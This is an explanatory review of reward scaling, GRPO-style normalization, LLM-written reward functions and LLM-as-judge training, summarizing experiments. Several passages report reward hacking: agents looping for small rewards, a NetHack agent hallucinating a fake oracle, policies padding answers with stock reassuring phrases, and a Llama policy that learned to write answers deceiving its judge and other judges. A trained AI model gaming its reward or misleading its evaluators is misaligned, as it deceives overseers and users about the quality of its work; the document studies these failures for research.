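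GRPO, which has no critic, was much more stable with raw scores. On Llama3.1-8B, the policy trained with raw scores still exploited the reward model, and its win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent, while with PAR it ended near 62 percent. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the final win rate was 84 percent with raw scores and 81 percent with PAR. These results fit the idea that a bound helps mainly by protecting the critic, but GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, which by itself would weaken the effect of a bound.

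Language models made most of these judgments. Two of the researchers also compared 200 pairs of answers themselves and preferred the PAR policy's answer 70 and 71.5 percent of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5 percent. The similar averages are reassuring, but the sample was small and the raters had a stake in the result.

### Scores from 0 to 1 and scores from −1 to 1

None of these comparisons isolates the choice between 0 and −1 as the lowest reward. The closest is a test of the hyperbolic tangent, which is sigmoid(2x) doubled and lowered by 1. Fu and colleagues found that centred versions of both curves beat the uncentred versions, but they were testing centring, not the range.

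The mathematics is clear when each answer gets a single score. Suppose a policy writes a good answer with probability p and a bad one otherwise, and p = sigmoid(θ), where θ is the number that training adjusts. Without a baseline, a good answer changes θ by its reward times (1 − p), and a bad answer changes it by its reward times −p, both multiplied by the learning rate. The table leaves out the learning rate:

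| Good answers | Rewards (bad, good) | Change after a good answer | Change after a bad answer | Average change | Noise relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| 10% | −1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 50% | −1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 90% | −1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.3 |

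The policy learns only from good answers on the 0-to-1 scale, but on the scale from −1 to 1 it also becomes less likely to repeat bad ones. Penalizing bad answers makes learning steadier when good answers are rare and noisier when they are common.

The average change always doubles, entirely because the scale is stretched. Subtracting 1 from every reward adds nothing on average. At p = 0.1, it adds −0.9 to the change in one case out of ten and 0.1 in the other nine, and these cancel. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves the general case. The probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so pushing every answer up or down by the same amount has no average effect.

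If the learner subtracts the policy's average reward as a baseline, the shift also disappears from each update. At p = 0.1, the average reward is 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale and −0.8 on the −1-to-1 scale, so a good answer's advantage doubles from 0.9 to 1.8. The other advantages also double. A designer could get the same result by keeping the 0-to-1 scale and doubling the learning rate.

### Why GRPO ignores the scale

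GRPO removes the stretch as well. Here are three groups of four answers:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.805 | 0.011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 0 | 0.671 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The learner receives the same training signal from the top two groups, although the judge's scores were almost equal in one and far apart in the other. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) feed a language model's scores from 0 to 1 directly into this formula. Converting the scores to the range from −1 to 1 would have almost no effect on training, because the only difference would come from a tiny constant they add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

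This makes GRPO convenient, but it also turns small random differences into large updates. If the differences between 0.79 and 0.82 are only noise in the judge's probabilities, the policy learns from that noise as strongly as from a real difference in quality. Whole-number ratings can have the same problem. Four ratings of 8 produce no update, but if one of them happens to come out as 9, that answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Expected scores almost never tie exactly, so noise in them almost always produces an update.

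The division also undoes much of the intended effect of a saturating curve. Suppose four answers beat the reference by 4, 5, 6 and 7 points. The sigmoid turns these into 0.982, 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999, and in PPO these tiny differences would barely move the policy. GRPO turns them into advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. The curve has brought the best answers closer together, but the overall push on the policy is as strong as with the raw scores. This may be another reason why PAR did less under GRPO, though Fu, Zhao and colleagues did not test it.

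### Training without the division

Liu and colleagues proposed removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation because they were concerned that it makes some questions count more than others. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success rate on a question. It is largest at 50 percent and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 100 percent, so dividing by it gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never gets right.

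*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, GRPO maximizes the average over questions of 2 × arcsin(√p), where p is the success rate on a question. Without the division by the standard deviation, the method maximizes the average of p itself. GRPO therefore weights a small improvement in p by 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50 percent and about 10 at 1 or 99 percent.

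The hardest questions may still get less training, because a group in which every answer fails produces no update. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) used groups of eight answers and found that updates had about 17 percent more weight for hard questions than for easy ones. But hard questions produced an update only 2.1 times per training run on average, compared with 5.3 times for easy ones.

Liu and colleagues' method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), also drops a second division, by answer length. That division spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. When they trained a small Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO produced rewards similar to GRPO's and much shorter wrong answers. Because they dropped both divisions together, the experiment can't separate their effects, but the shorter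 answers probably come from dropping the division by length.

Later experiments disagree about how much the division by the standard deviation matters:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to express its uncertainty accurately. Removing only this division raised the results by 0.06 on average across tasks.
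- *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters on school mathematics for 80 steps. Standard GRPO solved 52.6 percent of the test problems, and Dr. GRPO solved 52.9 and 54.4 percent in two runs. The gain is about as large as the difference between the two runs, so it could be chance.

Without the division, the size of the scores again affects the size of the updates. In the table of three groups, the largest advantage would be 0.015 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. The judge's tiny differences would have little effect on the policy, which is an improvement if they are noise. But the policy would also learn very slowly from a judge that scores real differences within a narrow band. Converting scores from a 0-to-1 scale to −1 to 1 would double every update.

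*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that Dr. GRPO is nearly identical to an older method that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. For a group of four, the older method's advantages are 4/3 as large as Dr. GRPO's.

The billion-parameter study also tried dividing by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, which makes sense only if rewards can't be negative. In a group with two good and two bad answers, the mean is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, but on the scale from −1 to 1 it is 0, which makes the division impossible. With one good answer out of four, the mean on the −1 to 1 scale would be −0.5, so the good answer would get a negative advantage.

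### Combining several rewards

Language-model judges often rate several qualities separately, and the scale then affects how much each quality counts. A program that simply adds the ratings before applying GRPO's formula lets the reward with the largest spread dominate. Suppose one reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a judge also rates style from 1 to 10:

| Answer | Correct | Style | Advantage from raw sum | Advantage with style mapped to −1 to 1 | Sum of separate advantages |
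|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −1.39 | −0.73 | −0.34 |
| B | 1 | 5 | −0.28 | **1.21** | **0.55** |
| C | 0 | 7 | 0.28 | −1.21 | −0.55 |
| D | 0 | 9 | **1.39** | 0.73 | 0.34 |

With the raw sum, the policy learns most from D, a wrong answer in polished prose. Mapping the style ratings onto the range from −1 to 1 puts B first. A common bounded scale therefore helps here, even though the scale of any single reward has no effect in GRPO.

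The last column shows the method in *GDPO* (2026), which computes a group-relative advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages, so the ranges of the original ratings no longer matter. A final step rescales all the advantages in a training batch together so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. A designer who wants correctness to count more can multiply its advantages by a larger weight, as *Decomposer* (2026) does for a model that turns music into code.

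Normalizing each reward separately also preserves distinctions that are lost when the rewards are summed first. If one answer meets two requirements and another meets neither, the sums are 2 and 0, and GRPO's advantages are 1 and −1. If the better answer meets only one requirement, the sums are 1 and 0, but the advantages are the same. GDPO gives 2 and −2 for the first pair and 1 and −1 for the second, before the final rescaling.

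*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a further problem with conflicting rewards. If one answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0.02 for brevity, and another scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, their totals are nearly tied at 1.02 and 1.00. GRPO turns these totals into advantages of 1 and −1. With GDPO, the two rewards cancel, so neither answer is favored.

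*GDPO* reports that its method prevented a training collapse that occurred with GRPO in mathematical reasoning. Like GRPO, however, the method is sensitive to noise. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to care for people with dementia, notes that a reward that varies little but has a consistent signal, such as one for safety violations, produces large advantages and so influences the policy. The same calculation gives a judge's style ratings as much influence as correctness even if the ratings range only from 0.79 to 0.82, whether or not those differences are meaningful.

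## Experiments with language-model rewards in games and simulated robots

The experiments on reward scales started from an existing reward, such as a game's points or a reward model's score. In games and simulated robots, researchers have also let a language model create the reward and then measured what the agents learned to do.

### Searching for reward code that works

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) was an early success. GPT-4 read the source code of a simulated robot task and wrote a batch of candidate reward functions. A program trained one policy on each function in a fast simulator and ranked the policies by the task's own score, such as how far a robot ran. GPT-4 then received the best function and statistics from its training run, and wrote an improved batch. The search covered hundreds of candidates. *Eureka*'s rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83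 percent of 29 tasks.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) relied less on search. The language model wrote a reward function from a compact description of the environment and corrected it if the code crashed. A person could then watch the trained robot and describe what to change. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated code did about as well as or better than expert-written code.

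Eureka's figure covers only the best reward functions found by a search, and a search can succeed even when most of the functions it tries are bad. If each function has a 30 percent chance of working, at least one of 16 works 99.7 percent of the time. A designer who sees only the best function can't judge how often a single function would fail.

The search also needs a task score that the designer can trust. In the boat race, ranking policies by the game's score would have put the circling boat first. A designer who wants "versatile" negotiation has no trustworthy score to use.

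### Thirteen tasks with and without generated rewards

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang and colleagues examined the failures that a search would discard. They used nine grid tasks and four tasks with continuous movement, trained every agent with PPO, and repeated most conditions with ten random seeds. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a new reward function for each run. Agents on the grid tasks trained for 3,000 episodes. The table gives the average success rate over the last 100 episodes, leaving out two grid tasks on which no method reached 1 percent:

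| Task | No shaping | One-shot code | Code after refinement | Hand-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Key, 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | **99.9%** |
| Door Key, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | **100%** |
| Key Corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | **86.7%** | 29.2% |
| Unlock Pickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | **24.3%** | 18.9% |
| Obstructed Maze | 0.5% | **7.4%** | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| Lava Gap | **64.4%** | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
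| Four Rooms | **27.2%** | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Generated rewards helped most where an unshaped agent almost never reached the goal. In Lava Gap, where the agent must find a gap in a strip of lava, the agent could learn from the task's own reward alone, and one-shot code made it perform considerably worse.

One-shot code averaged 58.3 percent success on the larger Door Key grid, but most runs must have ended near 0 or near 100 percent, because the standard deviation across runs was 47.3 points, close to the largest value possible with that average. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on five of the functions with five random seeds each. They estimated that the choice of function accounted for 96 percent of the variation in success, with an uncertainty interval from 66 to 100 percent.

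This explains why even a small search works well here. If 58.3 percent of reward functions succeed and the rest fail completely, the best of three should succeed about 93 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues generated three functions, tried each one briefly and trained on the best, which gave a success rate of 92.3 percent.

Results were weaker on the continuous tasks. One-shot code raised the success rate from 65.0 to 77.0 percent when a simple robot arm had to move to a target. With a more complex arm, refined code reached only 12.8 percent, compared with 6.5 percent without shaping. For two running and hopping robots, no generated reward was statistically reliably better than the default reward.

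### A reward for walking

One generated reward function for the larger Door Key grid gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for each forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5 percent of episodes.

Each of these payments lies well inside the range from −1 to 1. Even the last step of an 18-step solution earns only 0.97 + 0.02 = 0.99. But with γ = 0.99, moving forward forever would be worth

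0.02 + 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.99² + … = 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2.

A limit of 640 steps barely lowers this total. Solving the task in 18 steps earns about 0.82 for reaching the goal and at most 0.33 for forward steps, or at most about 1.15 altogether. An agent that walks in circles also has to turn, which earns nothing, but it still earns about 1.34 if it turns once after every two forward steps.

As with loitering, clipping rewards at 1 would change nothing. The reward for moving forward would have to fall below about 0.01 per step for a direct solution to be worth more than moving forward endlessly. A cap that low would also remove almost all of the reward for reaching the goal.

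Wang and colleagues call this failure reward flooding, because many small rewards together outweigh the reward for finishing. They found a second common failure, in which the language model's reward functions relied on wrong assumptions about the environment. Action 0 in these grids means "turn left" and action 2 means "move forward", but some functions treated the numbers as compass directions. Others relied on information that the environment did not provide. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

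When the prompt listed every action and every available piece of information, automatic checks no longer found undocumented fields or invalid action numbers in the accepted functions.

### What refinement fixed

In one run on the larger Door Key grid, the first reward function gave one-time bonuses for the key and the door, and 0.01 for each step the agent held the key. The agent solved 29 percent of trial episodes. The language model then removed the reward for holding the key and added rewards for exploring further to the right, which raised the trial success rate to 67 percent. Another revision raised it to 78 percent. The final version dropped the continuous exploration rewards and penalized the agent for staying still for more than 60 steps. After full training, the agent succeeded in 99 percent of episodes.

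The reward for holding the key may not have made stalling the best policy. If the agent picks up the key on its sixth step, holding it forever is worth about 0.95, while opening the door and finishing on step 18 is worth more than 1. A continuous bonus can slow learning even when stalling is not the best policy.

Refinement used up to 1,500 extra episodes for trials, but extra training doesn't explain its success. With the same total number of episodes, agents without reward shaping solved the larger Door Key grid 4.7 percent of the time, and agents with one-shot code solved it 57.9 percent of the time.

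The wording of the feedback mattered more. Wang and colleagues compared three versions:

| Feedback to the language model | Door Key, 8×8 | Key Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Trial results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Trial results and a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Trial results, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Most of the gain on Key Corridor came with the fixed list, which a designer can write before training. The specific warnings may have helped further, but with ten runs per condition, the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance.

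Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison. They gave the language model a full description of the environment and the list of common mistakes from the start, so that refinement added only the trial results, the previous code and the specific warnings. Each pair of runs started from the same reward function and random seed:

| Language model | Door Key, first function | Door Key, refined | Key Corridor, first function | Key Corridor, refined |
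|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For Opus 5 on Key Corridor, refinement improved four runs and left six unchanged. Four differences would all point in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Ten runs are too few to rule out a useful benefit from refinement, but better instructions evidently accounted for much of the large gains in the main experiment.

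### False alarms

The automatic check for reward hacking flagged high rewards with few successes, so it could detect the agent that walked in circles. It could also flag an agent that had begun to learn useful steps but had not yet finished the task, and the language model might then remove a bonus that was working.

Removing the check raised success on Key Corridor from 71 to 100 percent, with three runs per condition. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of false alarms. The evidence is weak because chance alone can evidently produce very large differences between such small groups of runs. Removing a different check lowered success from 71 to 18 percent, even though that check could not have issued any warnings in such short trials.

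The false alarms were obvious on the running and hopping robots. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero every time, while the average reward was around 2,000. It warned of reward hacking after every trial, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the check with one for falling or stagnant returns, which stopped the false warnings but did not reliably improve the results. On the hopping robot, training on the default reward for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 raised the return from 453 to 882, far more than any generated reward achieved.

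### When to trust a generated reward

A short trial can also reject a good reward because the policy is still too weak to benefit from it. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this using three candidate rewards for a simulated robot arm that has to open a cabinet. One gave frequent rewards for early progress. The other two were meant for later training, and one of them followed the actual task closely.

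The method saves the policy, the critic and the state of the learning algorithm at several points in training. From each point, it briefly trains one copy on each candidate reward, then compares the copies by the same measure of task success. Copies from the same point start with the same abilities, so differences between them depend less on luck in earlier training.

Early in training, the comparisons were unstable or favored the reward for early progress. Later, a different reward won consistently. Wu and colleagues therefore tested schedules that start with the first reward and then switch to the one that follows the task. The table shows average success scores from eight runs:

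| Training schedule | Highest score during training | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Task-based reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Same, with additional training | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Early-progress reward, then an early switch | **0.389** | **0.163** |
| Early-progress reward, then a switch twice as late | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The additional training in the second row uses the same amount of resources as comparing the rewards. It brought the highest score close to that of the best schedule, but the policy had lost almost all of its ability by the end. Switching early preserved much more of that ability, although the policy still usually failed.

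Rescaling the task-based reward to match the early-progress reward raised its highest score only from 0.215 to 0.235, so reward scale explained little of the advantage of switching. Rewarding behaviour that the policy could already produce at a given stage probably mattered more.

Changing the reward creates a problem for the critic, which has learned to predict returns under the old one. Wu and colleagues tried to smooth the change with potential-based shaping, using the old critic's predictions as the potential. The score peaked at 0.314 but ended at 0.036. Predictions from a critic with little training can guide learning poorly even if the shaping formula is correct.

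They also tested rewards written by language models. In a pool of candidates with minimal filtering, the early switch raised the highest score from 0.211 to 0.639. In a lightly curated pool, it rose only from 0.145 to 0.207, so the best schedule depended on the candidates. The paper gives a score of 0.800 for the first pool when the schedule was chosen on some runs and tested on others. For the second pool, it gives two different scores for this test, 0.298 and 0.125, so that result is hard to interpret.

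On other tasks, comparing rewards couldn't help because either all of them worked or none did. Every schedule reached the highest possible score when a robot had to balance a ball, and none made meaningful progress when it had to stack cubes.

### Rewards from game messages

Language models can also create a reward by comparing events. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, applied this to NetHack, a game in which a player explores a dungeon, collects objects and fights monsters. About 10 to 20 percent of its screens contain a short message, such as "The door opens." The method turns these messages into a reward in several steps:

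1. An existing agent plays many games. From the recorded screens, a program draws 500,000 pairs.
2. Llama 2 70B reads the two messages in each pair, describes what they mean for the game, and chooses the better one or neither.
3. A small reward model learns to give each message a score that agrees with these choices. If the language model chose neither, the training rule pushes the two scores together.
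4. A program subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation. It then replaces every score below the median with zero.
5. During play, it divides the remaining score by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode.
6. The agent trains with PPO on this reward, either alone or added to the game's own reward.

Dividing by N³ limits how much reward an agent can collect by repeating itself. If the first appearance of a message is worth 1, the second is worth 1/8 and the third 1/27, and the total never exceeds about 1.2 however often the message repeats. This rule would reduce the total reward for endless walking in Door Key, where each forward step earns 0.02, from 2 to at most 0.024.

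Without this division, Motif failed on the task of maximizing the game score. The language model favored messages about weapons and armor, which a human player would usually want to use. The agent could not use them in this version of the task, so it got stuck in endless loops trying to interact with them.

Setting low scores to zero removes noise, but it also removes penalties. Messages about attacking the player's pet had some of the lowest scores, so the agent received zero reward for them instead of a negative one. It still had a reason to prefer other actions, because those could produce messages with positive rewards.

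The agent trained with the full method never received the game score as a reward, but it scored higher than an agent trained directly on the score. It also survived longer and killed more monsters. It killed its pet in 33.4 percent of games, compared with 99.4 percent for the agent trained on the score, which can benefit from killing the pet. Rewarding every message equally worked much less well, so the language model's choices contributed more than a general incentive to produce messages.

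Klissarov and colleagues also changed the agent's behavior by changing the instructions to the language model. Compared with instructions that gave no goal, asking the model to favor gold increased the amount collected by 106 percent, and asking it to favor combat increased kills by 150 percent. Asking it to favor going deeper into the dungeon had a smaller effect, 17 percent.

### An exploit from two rewards

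In one task, the agent has to find the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, and earns a single task reward of 50 for doing so. Agents trained on this reward alone made no progress, while agents that also received the Motif reward completed the task in about 30 percent of attempts. However, these agents almost never left the first level, so they were usually getting the task reward without reaching the oracle.

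The agents had learned to make another creature look like the oracle. They survived for thousands of steps until they met a yellow mold, then killed it and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations. Monsters change their appearance during a hallucination. The agents then approached another monster without attacking it, even if it attacked them, and if it happened to look like the oracle, the program recorded a success.

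Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition. In their account, each reward produces acceptable behaviour on its own, but the two together produce an exploit. The agent learns to survive and fight from the Motif reward, and the task reward then gives it an incentive to use these abilities for the hallucination trick.

The account of how the agent acquired the necessary skills is convincing, but the task reward may not have been acceptable on its own. The task reward's program checked only whether a nearby character looked like the oracle, so the flaw existed before any training. Agents without the Motif reward were too weak to complete the task, either as intended or by exploiting the flaw, so their failure doesn't show what a stronger agent would have done with the same task reward. It would be more cautious to say that a useful shaping reward made the agent capable enough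 to exploit a faulty test of success.

Bounding the reward would not have fixed that test. With a task reward of 1 instead of 50, the real oracle and the hallucinated one would both have earned the agent 1. The task reward would also have been smaller relative to the Motif reward, which might have made the agent less likely to pursue either oracle.

Klissarov and colleagues removed the exploit by changing the success condition to exclude oracles seen during hallucinations. Agents with both rewards could still complete this version, though less often. This is good evidence that the shaping reward also helped with the real task.

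Rewording the instructions to the language model also changed the outcome. The new version had nearly the same meaning but called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked the model to comment on uncertainty. With the resulting reward, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. The rewording made no significant difference when the task was to maximize the game score. A designer could therefore test a prompt on one task, find no problem, and still get very different behaviour on another.

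Rewards from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led the agent to the oracle much more consistently than rewards from the 13- and 7-billion-parameter versions. However, the agent could succeed in the original task through hallucination, so a higher success rate there doesn't necessarily mean that it behaved more as intended.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Changing a success condition is easy once somebody has understood the exploit. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, developed a method that needs only comparisons between attempts at a task. It keeps the proxy reward and learns a correction:

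repaired reward = proxy reward + correction.

In each round, a policy trains on the current reward. The method then pairs the policy's attempts with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. A real or simulated person chooses the better attempt in each pair. A neural network learns a correction to the reward that fits these choices, and the next round starts with the corrected reward.

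Many different corrections can fit the same choice. In the Door Key example, endless forward movement is worth 2 and a direct solution at most 1.15. A correction could reverse this order by raising the value of the solution by more than 0.85 or by lowering the value of forward movement by the same amount. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed the training rule to favor the second option. It discourages changes to the better attempt when the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, and to both attempts when it ranked them correctly.

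The method favours lowering rewards over raising them because reward hacking usually involves behaviour that the proxy overrates. Raising the reward of the better attempt can also cause new errors, because the reference policy may have made mistakes. With an ordinary preference-learning rule, the repaired reward sometimes encouraged these mistakes, and training became less stable. The preference for lowering rewards fades over the rounds, so the method can still correct a reward that was too low.

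Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with known reward hacking. Three were versions of the tomato, traffic and insulin problems that Laidlaw and colleagues also used. In the fourth, a policy sets pandemic restrictions. The proxy reward left out the political damage from lockdowns, so the original policy kept strict rules in place even when infections were low.

On a scale where the reference policy scored 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scored 1, the repaired rewards produced policies that averaged above 0 over three runs on all four tasks. After two rounds of corrections, the method did better than every alternative on three tasks. On the traffic task, it matched a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons. Some alternatives eventually reached similar scores, but their performance often rose and fell between rounds, so a designer without access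 to the true reward would not know when to stop.

The repaired rewards did as well as the alternatives or better, even when the reference policy was randomly initialized. This is plausible because the method only needs a reference that contrasts with the exploit. Comparing two attempts that both exploit the proxy may provide very little information.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also proved that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people compare every possible pair of attempts without making mistakes, and that training finds the best policy for each repaired reward. In the experiments, a program generated noisy choices from the true reward, which is easier than asking people to judge thousands of steps of insulin treatment.

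People wrote all the proxy rewards in these experiments, so the study supports repairing language-model rewards only indirectly. The same formula could apply to generated reward code, but the comparisons would have to include the behaviour that the code overrates. Clipping the repaired reward to between −1 and 1 could also limit the repair, because no correction could lower a step's reward below −1, however disastrous the step.

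A reward may need more than one round of repair. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, longer training on the finished reward gave equal or better results, but in the insulin simulation it eventually made the policy worse.

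## Experiments that train language models on a language model's scores

An agent in Door Key either reaches the goal or doesn't, so a program can compare the agent's reward with the outcome. No program can check whether an essay is good or medical advice is sound, so researchers need another measure to tell whether a rising reward means better answers. In most of these experiments, that measure comes from a stronger model.

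### A stronger model in place of the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out the design that later studies copied:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called it the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth.
2. The gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs.
3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from these choices and served as proxies.
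4. A policy trained on a proxy's scores. The gold model also scored its answers, but those scores had no influence on the training.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For policies trained with PPO, the change in the gold score followed

gain = d × (a − b × log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks when log d is a/b − 1 and disappears when log d is a/b. A policy therefore loses everything it had gained once its KL divergence is about 7.4 times what it was at the peak. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

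Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, answers with higher proxy scores still have higher gold scores on average. If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, each extra proxy point adds an average of 0.8 gold points. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same holds for errors that never exceed a small fixed limit. The gold score fell, so the proxies must have made some other kind of error, such as overrating a particular type of answer.

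A KL penalty did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given KL divergence. Its effect was much like that of stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

If a policy learns to write answers that mislead both the proxy and the gold model, this design wrongly counts that as a success.

### Labels held between 40 and 60 percent

In *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), a language model chose the less harmful of two answers to a provocative request, following a written principle drawn at random from a set of 16. A reward model then learned from these choices and from people's choices of the more helpful answer.

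When the labelling model chose an answer without reasoning first, its probabilities made good labels, much better than 0 or 1. When it reasoned first, it usually settled on one answer, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Clamping the labels to between 20 and 80 percent helped slightly, and clamping to between 40 and 60 percent helped more. The paper presents this as an informal observation and gives no figures.

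The Bradley-Terry formula shows how strong the narrower clamp is. A reward model that fits a label p exactly gives the two answers scores that differ by

log(p ÷ (1 − p)).

A 99 percent label requires a reward gap of about 4.6 points, an 80 percent label 1.39, and a 60 percent label only 0.41. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, a gap of 0.41 would multiply the odds of the better answer by about 58, and a gap of 4.6 would multiply them by nearly 10²⁰.

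Clamping limits the labels, but the reward still has no maximum. In a chain of five answers where each beats the next with a 60 percent label, the rewards of the first and last would differ by 1.62 points, and a longer chain would produce a larger difference. The clamp also discards information, because labels of 61 and 99 percent both become 60.

It did not prevent reward hacking either. Policies trained for too long became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative requests. A reassuring phrase probably made an answer look less harmful in many comparisons, so the policy could earn more reward by using it everywhere.

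Crowdworkers who talked to the models found those trained with AI labels more harmless than those trained only on human labels, with little loss of helpfulness. The comparison was somewhat biased towards the AI labels, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer thoughtful answers over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

### Judges that answer at once and judges that reason first

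In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale applied the stronger-scorer design to modern judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the reference judge. It scored about 164,000 answers in whole numbers from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce these scores.

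Some of these judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning and then training with GRPO. The GRPO reward for each valid score was 1 − (error² ÷ 81), so a judge that gave a 7 where the reference judge gave a 9 received 0.95. The reward for an invalid score was −1.

Three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Their reward was the judge's expected score, as in direct RLAIF. The reference judge scored their answers to 1,000 separate requests. The table gives the agreement between each training judge and the reference judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect, and the course of the policies' scores under the reference judge:

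| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answers at once | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, answers at once, with criteria for each request | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasons, but never saw the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasons briefly | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, reasons at medium length | 86.0 | Better, but below the last two rows |
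| 4B, reasons at length | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasons at length | 89.3 | Keep rising |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on fixed answers poorly predicted how well policies trained on its scores would do. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge more closely than the small reasoning judge did, but the policies trained on its scores ended up with low reference scores. With larger non-reasoning judges, reference scores still fell, though later and from a higher peak.

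All the rewards in these runs were between 0 and 9, and most of the failing policies reached the maximum of 9 from their training judge. The bound limited the size of the reward but did not affect which answers earned it. Converting the rewards to a scale from −1 to 1 would have changed the maximum to 1 but hardly affected the training, because GRPO's normalization cancels the conversion.

Liu and colleagues also tried KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 on a policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge. The policy exploited the judge at every setting.

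### Answers that deceived other judges

An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy learned to write answers that misled the judge instead of helping the user, which explains why the last two rows of the table look like the solution. The reference scores rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply. The researchers then inspected more than 100 answers and found that all of them misled the judge in this way.

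The judges' instructions already required very low scores for answers written to manipulate the score. The researchers then revised the reference judge's instructions several times, adding rules aimed at this specific behaviour, but it still gave such answers high scores.

The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. In creative writing, the policy had a win rate of 89.6 percent against Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 85.2 percent for Gemini 2.5. On harder requests, where the opponent was o3-mini, its win rate was only 39.1 percent. The two other policies, which started from different models, did worse on the benchmark.

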